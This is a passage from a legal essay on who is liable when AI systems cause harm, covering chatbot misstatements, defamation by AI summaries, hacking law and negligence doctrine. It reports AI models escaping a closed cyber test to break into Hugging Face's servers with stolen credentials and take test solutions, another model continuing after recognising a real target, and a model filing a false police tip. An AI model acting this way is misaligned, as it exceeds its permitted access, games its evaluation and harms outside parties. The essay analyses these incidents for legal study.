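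Air Canada's argument in Moffatt would have freed it from responsibility for its human staff as well as its chatbot, so it would have been a bad argument even if Moffatt had spoken to a person. People often cite the case as the one in which an airline tried to blame its AI, but that was the tribunal's description of where the argument led. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that an employee represented the airline, and that apparently neither side gave any evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore did not have to consider a system that invents answers its owner could not have predicted. Its reasoning would probably cover one, though, because a customer reading the website cannot tell which kind of chatbot is answering.

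In England the Taskforce reached a similar position through more careful reasoning. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, it suggested that a person could be liable for a chatbot's false statement if they held the chatbot out as communicating on their behalf or represented that its statements were true. Either can be implied. A business may imply that it authorises everything on its website, including a chatbot, and a court would then probably treat the chatbot's statements as made by or for the business. But someone who merely passes on text as AI-generated output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy. A travel agent who forwards an itinerary with the words "this is what the AI suggested, I haven't checked it" is much less likely to be liable than one whose own booking assistant recommends a ferry that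 doesn't run.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, therefore advise businesses to tell users that a chatbot is an AI, that it may be wrong and that its views are not the organisation's. The disclaimer about views may work more easily than the other two. An airline can plausibly disown a chatbot's opinion of a film, but it is harder to disown an answer about its own fares when it provided the chatbot to give such answers.

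Attribution doesn't settle the whole claim. Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation, and Lerners, another Canadian firm, lists what the tribunal had to find: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance and loss. The Taskforce suggests that a court assessing negligence should concentrate on the careless acts that let the output through, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment. In *Moffatt* the tribunal found negligence apparently without evidence about the chatbot's design. A better-prepared defendant could accept that the words were its own, prove that it had tested the system thoroughly, and perhaps win. The customer would then lose because of a no-fault gap, even though the court had attributed the words to the defendant.

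### Google's summaries

A court in Munich has since dealt with a system that did make things up. When someone searched for a German publisher's name together with the word for a scam, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with its search results, stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Two publishing companies went to court, and on 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

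Google relied on the protection that German courts have long given to search engines. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect interferer, which is liable only after someone notifies it of a manifest infringement. The court instead classed Google as a direct interferer, which is liable for its own content.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the court's written reasons. The two overviews reworded the search results under new headings and included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The first source cited in both was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers. The court held that Google was responsible for the system's output because it had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

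The Munich court's remaining reason bears most directly on the liability gap. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false claims. If Google then had to remove only obvious violations, the court said, victims of less obvious ones would have no adequate legal protection. The five-premise argument leaves the loss with the victim because there is no one else to blame, whereas the court treated that as a reason to hold Google responsible.

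Google also argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a casual reader may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that nothing in the overviews indicated they might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to verify every link. This reasoning leaves some room for a defence based on a prominent warning, though perhaps not much.

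The absence of a human author hurt Google on one point. Part of what the overviews said was opinion, which German constitutional law protects strongly, but the court gave that protection less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it as a conviction. The court therefore treated the words as Google's own when deciding who must answer for them, but not when weighing Google's freedom of expression. This apparent inconsistency is defensible if free expression protects what people think, while responsibility for a statement can rest on control.

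Vetrugno sees the German courts converging, and concludes that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". The decisions he cites point that way but are more tentative. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and a court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law, with an appeal permitted to the Federal Court of Justice. A Frankfurt court accepted that an AI Overview could in principle create liability, but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

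The Munich ruling is preliminary, and Google told reporters that it would appeal, according to ASIS International. The ruling is also only an order to stop, so it doesn't compensate anyone for past harm. The publishers had complained on 2 February, eight days before a further search produced much the same text. Because Google had notice, the court left open whether a provider is liable for a falsehood that nobody has yet pointed out.

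### Who publishes a libel

No court in England had tested defamation law on harm from language models as of November 2025, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025). A claimant must show that a statement identified them, reached a third party and caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. They generally need not prove that the defendant meant to lie. For AI, the difficult element is publication, because a defendant is liable only for what it published.

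The Taskforce's draft distinguished primary publishers, who create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, who spread what others have created and have more statutory protection. That distinction assumes that somebody created the material. The final version instead suggests that a person is a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, a defendant is more likely to meet this test if a human reviewed the output before it went out, or if the defendant deliberately deployed the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

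The second factor would probably cover Google's overviews without any need to decide who wrote them. It is less clear how far up the supply chain the test reaches. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the Taskforce's view that even a foundation model developer that merely licensed its general-purpose model to someone else might be a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. Such a developer might not know the statement existed until someone complained. If it could then block the statement but left it up, its position would start to resemble Goldman's with the burning tree.

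The first factor could discourage businesses from checking their systems' output, because a firm that checks is more likely to count as a publisher. The second factor removes most of that disincentive for a commercial publisher, which counts as one whether or not it checks. Checking would also help it avoid serious errors.

A defendant can also lose defences when a system acts autonomously. A website operator has a special defence for material that a user posted, but Bishop and Richards-Gaskin question who, if anyone, a court would treat as the "poster" of an AI-generated statement. A newspaper can defend a statement if it reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest, but nobody can have believed that about a statement nobody had read.

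### When the rule depends on what someone knew

In all these cases, the court could attribute the words without asking what anyone was thinking. A court must ask that question when a rule makes knowledge or intention part of the wrong.

Deceit is the tort of inducing someone to rely on a statement that the speaker does not believe. Slaughter and May reports the Taskforce's suggestion that a person will be liable for an AI-generated statement only if they knew enough about the parameters of what the system would say and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true. A manager who instructs a sales agent to tell every customer that a car has had one owner, knowing that many have had several, commits deceit even though the agent composes each message. If the manager only told the agent to sell cars, and the agent began inventing previous owners, a claim in deceit would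 probably fail. The company in the Law Commission's example, whose system lied to investors, has the same defence in criminal law.

American libel law has a comparable rule. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that no one can show that a language model acted with actual malice, so courts should stop looking for it. Such requirements exist to protect people's liberty and to avoid frightening them out of public discussion, and these reasons do not apply to a program because it has no liberty and cannot be frightened.

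Although liability cannot frighten a program, it can frighten the company that would pay the damages. A developer liable for every careless falsehood about a politician might stop its model from discussing politicians at all, which would be a loss to users. The model's lack of a mind does not settle whether that loss is serious enough to justify keeping the malice rule, which depends on the interests of users and the public.

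### The July intrusion under American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA, is the main federal statute against hacking in the United States. Its broadest provision, which the court in *Sandvig v. Sessions* called the Access Provision, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. In practice almost any machine connected to the internet is protected. Most of the elements fit the intrusion into Hugging Face easily:

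| Element | The intrusion in July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A person, "whoever", accessed a computer | The models entered Hugging Face's servers. They are not persons, but OpenAI is, and it was running them. | Disputed |
| The access was intentional | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted it. | Disputed |
| The access was without authorisation | The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. | Yes |
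| The computer was protected | The servers were online and in commercial use. | Yes |
| The person obtained information | The models took solutions to the test they were sitting. | Yes, if the access was OpenAI's |

An appeal court considered the word "whoever" weeks after the intrusion. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store, and in March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, set the injunction aside. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first circuit ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

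The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). An assistant is not a person, so someone else had to be accessing Amazon's computers, and the court held that it was the user, not Perplexity. *Amazon v Perplexity* therefore supports the first half of the second premise, because the visit to the store was not the assistant's act, but undermines the second half, because the visit was still an act and belonged to the user.

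The ruling helps OpenAI only to a limited extent. It means that a company does not access a computer merely because it built the AI that did. But in July OpenAI was both the maker and the user of the models, with no customer directing them. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that liability may also depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other company's servers. OpenAI's models did not reach Hugging Face through a customer's device. OpenAI therefore looks more exposed than Perplexity was on the question of who accessed the servers.

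Intention is harder to establish. Perplexity's users wanted to visit Amazon, but OpenAI's staff wanted the models to attack the targets in a closed test and had tried to keep them off the internet. Above the Law, a legal news site, published the view that what the staff wanted doesn't matter, because the models "were certainly seeking to access Hugging Face's system on purpose" and the statute requires nothing more. This is difficult to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's reading. If only a person can be the "whoever", that person must have the intention, and the models' purpose is irrelevant unless the law attributes it to OpenAI, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for corporations that use algorithms.

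Others argue that the humans' own decisions could be enough for liability. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) cite a provision covering a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They suggest that a company could be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it sets a highly capable model to exploiting software flaws, disables its safeguards and leaves it with a restricted link to the outside world.

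They may well be right that this was reckless. But under the provision they cite, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Somebody who deliberately enters a hospital's network and recklessly crashes it is guilty, but it is not obvious that somebody who recklessly lets a program get into the network has accessed it intentionally.

Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-replicating program in 1988 that spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. The court upheld his conviction. The case rules out one possible defence, that a program acting by itself breaks the link to its author. It is less helpful on intention, because Morris meant his program to get into other people's computers, and that intention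 is missing in the July incident. He misjudged how quickly the program would copy itself, but the court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the damage. A closer modern equivalent to Morris's case would be a firm that sends an agent to break into one live server without permission and finds that it has broken into a thousand.

The same is true of *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which owners complained that a remote software update had damaged their cars. The court found that they had adequately alleged intent, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

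Lawyers sometimes say that a person intends a result they know to be practically certain, even if they don't want it. OpenAI's warning signs fall well short of showing that it intended the access in this sense. A team had seen models reach the internet without permission, but that didn't mean it knew they would enter someone else's servers. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) predicts that the next organisation in this position will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the consequences. That seems likely, but better foresight mostly turns carelessness into recklessness, and it would count as intention only if it came close to certainty.

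Anthropic's position on intention is stronger still, because its staff believed the models were offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four such intrusions, including one from January that the company found later in transcripts its first scan had missed. In one of the three it first disclosed, a model carried on after recognising that its target was real. If an employee had done that, the recognition would be damning evidence. Here the only "knowledge" of a real victim was in the model, and no rule yet lets a prosecutor use it against the company.

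Hugging Face would meet the same difficulties in a civil suit, because the CFAA allows a claim only for damage or loss suffered "by reason of a violation". President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, but it does not change the elements of the offence, so a court would still have to decide whether the access was illegal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet considered how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion.

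English law seems even less likely to produce a conviction. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, that the intended access be unauthorised, and that the person know it is. OpenAI certainly caused computers to perform functions, and it intended the models to access the test's own targets, but it had every right to allow that. The models also gained unauthorised access elsewhere, but OpenAI did not intend them to.

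### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

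Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have, and reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The police, however, said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems sending false information to law enforcement.

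Offences of giving false information to the police typically require that a person knew the information was false. Here no human knew the tip existed. A claim in deceit fails for the same reason, and also because nobody relied on the tip or lost anything. The case is therefore a clear example of an attribution gap, although it caused little harm.

Suppose instead that the model had named a real person, an officer had read the tip, and the police had arrested that person at work. The arrested person might consider a defamation claim, which needs no intent to lie. The Taskforce's test would make that claim difficult, because nobody at Anthropic reviewed the tip and Anthropic did not deploy the model to publish statements in the course of its business. One could argue that Anthropic authorised any form the model submitted by telling it to perform tasks on random pages, but a court might reject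 that argument as too loose. Negligence is a more promising claim, because a reasonable developer would probably have thought about whether to run a model on live websites without blocking it from submitting forms.

Anthropic would find it harder to plead ignorance a second time, because it now knows that a model given this task may contact the police. Repeating the exercise without a safeguard might be reckless, and some offences and torts require only recklessness.

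### What remains of the attribution gap

A single falsehood can illustrate how the English rules apply. The chatbot on a coach company's website falsely tells a customer that a rival's coaches have failed their safety inspections, so the customer buys a more expensive ticket and the rival loses business.

The customer can argue that the coach company made the statement, because the company put the chatbot on its website to answer customers. The customer can then recover for negligent misrepresentation if the company was careless in choosing or testing the chatbot. The rival can probably sue the company as the publisher of a libel if the harm was serious. Neither needs to identify a person who thought of the statement. But if the customer sues for deceit, or the state prosecutes for fraud, the case will fail unless somebody at the company knew roughly what the chatbot was saying or did not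 care whether it was true. A manager who reads the rival's letter of complaint and leaves the chatbot running does know what it is saying.

The first premise holds, but the second is true only of the system itself. Courts in Canada and Germany have already attributed to businesses what their systems told the public, and the Taskforce expects English courts to do much the same. For offences and torts that require intent, there is a liability gap as long as the people behind the system do not know what it is doing. The rule on vicarious liability leaves another gap for physical harm like the roofer's, where no intention is needed but a careful firm has no employee whose mistake it must pay for.

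Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would close much of this gap for victims who want compensation. They suit criminal law less well, because an engineer who misconfigured a test environment would face conviction for hacking based on what a reasonable engineer would have noticed, under a statute written for people who break in deliberately. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should instead be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real cyber harm. A prosecutor would then not have to attribute the model's purposes to anyone, because the relevant act would be the release, which people carry out.

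## Foreseeability, causation and proof in negligence

Negligence locates fault in what people did or failed to do, such as releasing an agent without testing it, so the claimant doesn't have to treat the system's output as anybody's act. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main tort for harm from foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. But the claimant must also show that the harm was foreseeable and that carelessness caused it, and both are harder to prove when nobody can fully predict or explain what the system does.

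In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances. It turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, something nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. If the resident sues the developer in an American court, foreseeability can come up at three stages.

The court may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the developer owed the resident a duty of care. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell, exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. The resident has a stronger case for a duty than Palsgraf did, since anyone asleep in a house is plainly at risk from its stove.

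Foreseeability matters again when the court decides whether the developer breached its duty. American judges often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless to omit a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a lock on night-time use of the stove would cost $20,000 to develop and would prevent a $5 million fire. If a reasonable developer would have put the chance of that fire at 1 in 100, PL is $50,000 and leaving out the lock was careless. At 1 in 1,000, PL is only $5,000 and leaving it out was not careless.

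Finally, a defendant pays only for harm of the same general kind as the risk it carelessly created. American lawyers call this limit proximate cause, and English lawyers usually call it remoteness. If the resident had smelled nothing and tripped while getting a glass of water, the developer would owe nothing for the fall, even if the stove was on at the time.

### The argument from emergent behaviour

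Curtis Karnow, a lawyer who later became a California judge, argued in 1996 that intelligent programs working together across networks would fail in ways no designer could foresee. Courts look for a reasonably foreseeable cause, and he thought they would not find one. Other scholars have since made similar arguments about emergent behaviour, meaning conduct that arises from a system's learning or interactions and that nobody programmed. In Abungu's summary, Yavar Bathaee argues that if the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, it is hard to see how a "reasonable person" could.

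Ryan Calo, an American law professor, illustrates the argument with a hypothetical hybrid car. Its designers give it the goal of saving fuel and some freedom to experiment. The car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the closed garage. The fumes kill everyone in the house. The designers say they had expected crashes and breakdowns but had never imagined that the car would poison people.

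Calo thinks the designers might win even under strict liability. He points to a 1954 case in which a company's blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their young. The Washington court did not hold the company strictly liable, because blasting is dangerous on account of flying debris and shaking ground rather than the way nervous mink behave.

### The kind of harm and the path to it

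Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, replies that negligence requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable. The maker of a diagnostic tool knows that the tool will misread some scans and that patients may go untreated as a result, even though the maker cannot know which scans.

English courts have long held, though not always consistently, that a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if it happens in an unforeseeable way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords held that burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable even though the explosion was not, so the boy won. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, somebody knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid at a factory. It caused no harmful splash, but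 a minute or two later an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. He lost because the Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash.

Both victims were burned by something that everybody knew could burn them. The results differ because one court described the accident broadly and the other narrowly, and lawyers in AI cases will argue over descriptions in the same way. Calo's designers would want the court to consider "a fuel-saving program that teaches itself to run the engine at night", while the family's lawyers would call it "carbon monoxide from an engine running in a closed garage", one of the best-known dangers of petrol cars.

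The family's description seems better because it is the one that matters for choosing a precaution. The designers had given the car control of its engine and freedom to experiment, so they could have barred it from running the engine while parked in a closed space, without having to guess why it might do so. That rule would have worked whether the cause was a fuel-saving experiment, a software bug or a teenager using the app.

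Herbosch's reply is weaker for general-purpose agents. He relies partly on current systems being "weak" AI, limited to particular tasks with readily identifiable harms, and he accepts that the position may change as agents become more autonomous. The possible harms are harder to identify when an agent can browse the web, write code and spend money. It is certainly foreseeable that such an agent "might do something harmful on a computer", but that is too vague for a developer to know what to prevent. Each published incident does make a more specific harm foreseeable, however, and breaking into an outsider's servers has been foreseeable since July 2026.

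The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a position close to Herbosch's. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), it thinks a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an AI system acting autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The answer would depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, how autonomous it was, and how much supervision it had or should have had. The claimant must still prove the other elements of negligence.

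Lawyers have drawn different lessons from the Taskforce about highly autonomous systems. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce acknowledges courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both can be right, because greater autonomy leaves fewer users to blame and makes some kind of misbehaviour easier to expect, but also makes the particular misbehaviour harder to predict. How these effects balance will depend on how broadly judges describe the harm.

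### The tiger as a superseding cause

A developer can also concede that it was careless but argue that the system's own conduct came between that carelessness and the harm. The American doctrine of superseding cause covers intervening forces of nature as well as the acts of other people. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) discusses the suggestion that a learning system's experiences after sale could make its behaviour so unpredictable that it counts as a superseding cause. The developer would then escape liability for whatever the system had learned to do.

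Kowert expects this to fail, and quotes an example from Judge Richard Posner. A zoo that carelessly lets a tiger out cannot defend itself by blaming the tiger for the mauling, because the zoo had a duty to keep the tiger in precisely because tigers maul people. Similarly, if a developer should have restricted an agent because agents sometimes act erratically, the agent's erratic behaviour is no excuse.

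American courts have also become less willing to excuse defendants because the chain of events was unusual. In *Derdiarian v. Felix* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car knocked a worker into a container of boiling liquid, and he caught fire. He sued the contractor for failing to secure the site. The court held that the contractor could be liable without having anticipated the precise manner of the accident, and left foreseeability to the jury.

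Kowert adds that superseding cause matters less now that juries can divide fault. Under the older rules, a judge often had to make a slightly careless defendant pay for everything or nothing. In one of Kowert's hypotheticals, a driver swerves towards an autonomous car for fun, and the car dodges and hits an innocent motorist. Suppose the damages are $1 million and the jury puts 90% of the fault on the driver and 10% on the developer. In some states the developer owes $100,000. Others keep joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from either defendant, so the developer may have to pay $1 million and try to recover $900,000 from the driver. If the driver has no money, the victim bears that $900,000 loss under the first rule and the developer bears it under the second.

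This solution works only if another person shares the fault. If nobody had provoked the swerve, the jury could not sensibly assign 90% of the fault to the software, because software cannot pay damages. Posner's tiger example is the better answer in that case, but it helps only where the developer was careless about the specific danger that caused the harm.

### Deciding duty by category

Abungu worries more about the start of a lawsuit than the end. Some American states presume a duty of care, and some have removed foreseeability from the question of duty. Others, including New York, look closely at the particular facts when deciding duty, which lets a judge dismiss a case before a jury hears it.

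Abungu gives the example of an agent that schedules operations for a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer says the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. A judge who accepted this at the duty stage would end the claim.

Abungu would instead have judges decide the duty question by category. They would treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable at that stage. The family could then take its case to a jury, which would decide whether the developer had been careless and whether this death was too remote.

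Abungu argues that developers shouldn't be able to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they created, because opacity and unpredictability are design choices. Developers could use simpler, more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but prefer complex neural networks because they perform better.

This goes too far as a claim about engineering, because nobody knows how to build a capable general-purpose agent out of decision trees. For many products, the choice is between an opaque system and no system. But a weaker version of the legal conclusion still holds. A developer that knows it cannot predict its system's behavior has learned something about the risk, and a reasonable person would respond with more testing or narrower permissions.

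The proposal is also more limited than it first appears. It covers only personal injury, so it would not help a company whose data an agent had stolen. Abungu would also leave proximate cause unchanged, and accepts that a plaintiff can lose on that element if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. The hospital's developer could therefore argue again that the interaction was unusual, although this time it would have to persuade a jury.

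### Comparing accident rates

Mihailis Diamantis proposes a negligence standard under which breach would depend less on what anyone foresaw. The standard would compare an AI system's accident rate with the combined rate of all the humans and AI systems that do the same task. A firm would fall below the standard if its system had a higher rate.

Suppose human drivers in a city cover 90 million miles a year with 4 accidents per million miles, and AI drivers cover 10 million miles with 1 per million. Together they have 370 accidents in 100 million miles, so the benchmark is 3.7 accidents per million miles. A manufacturer whose cars have 3 per million passes. If AI drivers later cover 90 million miles, human drivers cover 10 million, and their separate rates stay the same, the total falls to 130 accidents and the benchmark to 1.3. The manufacturer now fails with the same cars. The standard tightens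 as safer systems spread, without a judge having to decide what counts as good AI engineering.

This standard would help victims because they could prove carelessness without showing how the system works internally. But someone would have to count both the accidents and the total amount of activity, which is feasible for driving and much harder for an agent that does tasks as different as booking a holiday and reorganising a company's accounts. An average can also hide a specific danger, since a car with an excellent overall record might still be bad at recognising wheelchairs. A court would need to decide whether the relevant task was driving or driving near wheelchair users, and the result could depend on that choice.

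### Proving that carelessness made a difference

A victim who has proved carelessness must still show that the harm would not have happened without it. Herbosch explains why this is difficult. Even a well-trained system makes errors, so the victim of a badly trained one may be unable to show that better training would have prevented the particular error that caused the harm. If the carelessness was in relying on the system at all, the defendant can point out that a human might have made the same mistake.

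The evidence is often unavailable as well. Lior (2024) writes in *Holding AI Accountable* that companies that develop AI often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Enyo Law notes that nobody in a typical supply chain can see all of it. The developer may not know how a customer used the model, and the customer may not know how the developer trained it.

APIL, which represents personal injury lawyers, told the Taskforce that uncertainty about causation would make these claims very risky for law firms to take on. Injured people would then struggle to find a lawyer. Difficulty proving causation can therefore stop a claim before a judge considers the evidence.

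The Taskforce has several answers for different kinds of ignorance, including one for cases where a record should exist but doesn't. A&O Shearman reports that if a defendant's failure to keep information helped create the uncertainty, a court could draw inferences against the defendant or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the examples of an application developer that should have made sure its product recorded certain inputs, and a professional who should have written down a decision about whether an output was reliable.

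American courts have sometimes gone further and shifted the burden of proof, as Abungu notes. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw how it happened. California's highest court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. An activity log serves a similar purpose for an AI agent. It can help someone stop the agent in time, and it shows afterwards what happened.

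These rules help only if the defendant should have kept the record. Herbosch argues that reasonable care may already include logging, and the EU's AI Act requires it for some systems. But a chatbot provider that deletes conversations after a month to protect users' privacy has a good reason for lacking a record, and a court might be reluctant to hold that against it.

### Running the system again

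Experts can sometimes fill a gap in the evidence by experiment. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes re-running prompts and scenarios, and A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. This is an advantage over most accident cases, where experts cannot repeat the event itself many times with a different safeguard.

Suppose an AI agent emptied a customer's account, and the bank had carelessly left out a spending check. An expert runs the same task 1,000 times without the check, and the account ends up empty 300 times. In another 1,000 runs with the check, it ends up empty 60 times. If the check never causes a loss that would otherwise have been avoided, it would have prevented 240 of the 300 losses, or 80%. The customer can then argue that the check would probably have saved the money.

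If the check had reduced the losses only to 200, it would have prevented 100 of 300, or 33%. The customer would lose the case, even after proving that the bank was careless and that its carelessness made the loss 50% more likely. In general, a claimant who has only these rates must show that the carelessness more than doubled the risk. English judges have also been wary of deciding cases on statistics alone, so even 80% might need support from other evidence.

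Some American courts avoid this all-or-nothing result through the "loss of chance" doctrine, which would give the customer roughly a third of the loss. Herbosch notes that courts mainly use it in medical malpractice cases, and argues for extending it to AI in fields like medicine. In England, the House of Lords refused in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of recovering from cancer after a doctor's careless delay.

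Experiments also require access to the system as it was at the time of the incident. The developer may have retired the model, the websites that the agent visited may have changed, and the defendant usually controls whatever remains. A claimant who cannot recreate the conditions will learn how the system behaves in general, which may be weak evidence of how it behaved during the incident.

### When several firms contributed

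Even when experts can establish what happened, the ordinary test of causation can give an absurd answer. Suppose three firms supply parts of a system that sets drug doses. Each makes a careless error that adds 4 milligrams to a patient's dose, so the patient receives 12 milligrams too much and is injured. Any excess over 6 milligrams would have caused the injury. If any one firm had not made its error, the excess would still have been 8 milligrams and the patient would still have been injured, so on the ordinary test none of the three firms caused the injury.

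English law can deal with this through the principle of material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that it applies where several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant need only show that a party's breach probably made a material contribution. The principle already covers some industrial disease and clinical negligence claims, and the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally. The Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply it to AI.

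The patient must still prove that each firm's error contributed. If only one error reached the patient and nobody can tell which, the patient cannot rely on material contribution. The closest precedent is *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), which concerned workers who developed mesothelioma after several employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not establish which exposure caused the disease, so every employer could have escaped liability by blaming the others. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that each employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

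Matthew Lavy's reassurance about causation was based on the mesothelioma cases, but *Fairchild* is a narrow exception. A&O Shearman points out that courts have not applied it outside personal injury, although some lawyers argue that they should. A company that has lost data or money to an agent therefore cannot rely on it.

*Fairchild* also depends on proof being scientifically impossible. Mesothelioma victims could not repeat their working lives with one employer removed, but an expert may be able to re-run an AI system with one component replaced. If that experiment is possible but too expensive, *Fairchild* does not help the claimant. If it is impossible only because somebody deleted the logs, a court would more naturally draw inferences from the missing records.

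Another limit comes from *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). A premature baby lost his sight after doctors carelessly gave him too much oxygen, but several other conditions common in premature babies could also have caused the blindness. The House of Lords held that showing the excess oxygen was one possible cause did not prove that it was the actual cause, and ordered a new trial. *Fairchild* left that decision standing. A patient whose misdiagnosis might have come from bad training data, a blurred scan or a careless doctor seems closer to the position of the baby in *Wilsher* than to that of the asbestos workers in *Fairchild*.

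### The losses that reasonable care leaves behind

Better evidence cannot help a victim if nobody was careless. Suppose a company runs an agent service that causes 10 harms a month, each costing the victim £50,000. A check costing the company £100,000 a month would prevent 6 of them. Having staff review every action would cost a further £300,000 a month and prevent 2 more.

| Monthly precautions | Cost of precautions | Harms left | Victims' losses | Total cost |
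|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 10 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Automatic check | £100,000 | 4 | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| Check and staff review | £400,000 | 2 | £100,000 | £500,000 |

Under Hand's formula, the company must add the check, because it costs £100,000 and prevents £300,000 of harm. It need not add the staff review, which would cost £300,000 and prevent only £100,000. A company that installs the check has taken reasonable care, so the other four victims each month cannot recover in negligence. Their combined loss of £200,000 falls in the no-fault gap.

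The example assumes that the company could estimate these figures in advance, that no cheaper precaution exists and that running the service at all is reasonable. It also assumes that the victims have no claim in contract or under a strict liability rule, and that the court weighs costs against benefits in this way. English judges consider similar factors less mechanically, and they may require more care where the harm is death or serious injury.

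American juries can be even less forgiving. Kowert writes that General Motors defended the position of the fuel tank in its pickup trucks by arguing that the trucks were safer overall than most vehicles on the road. A jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

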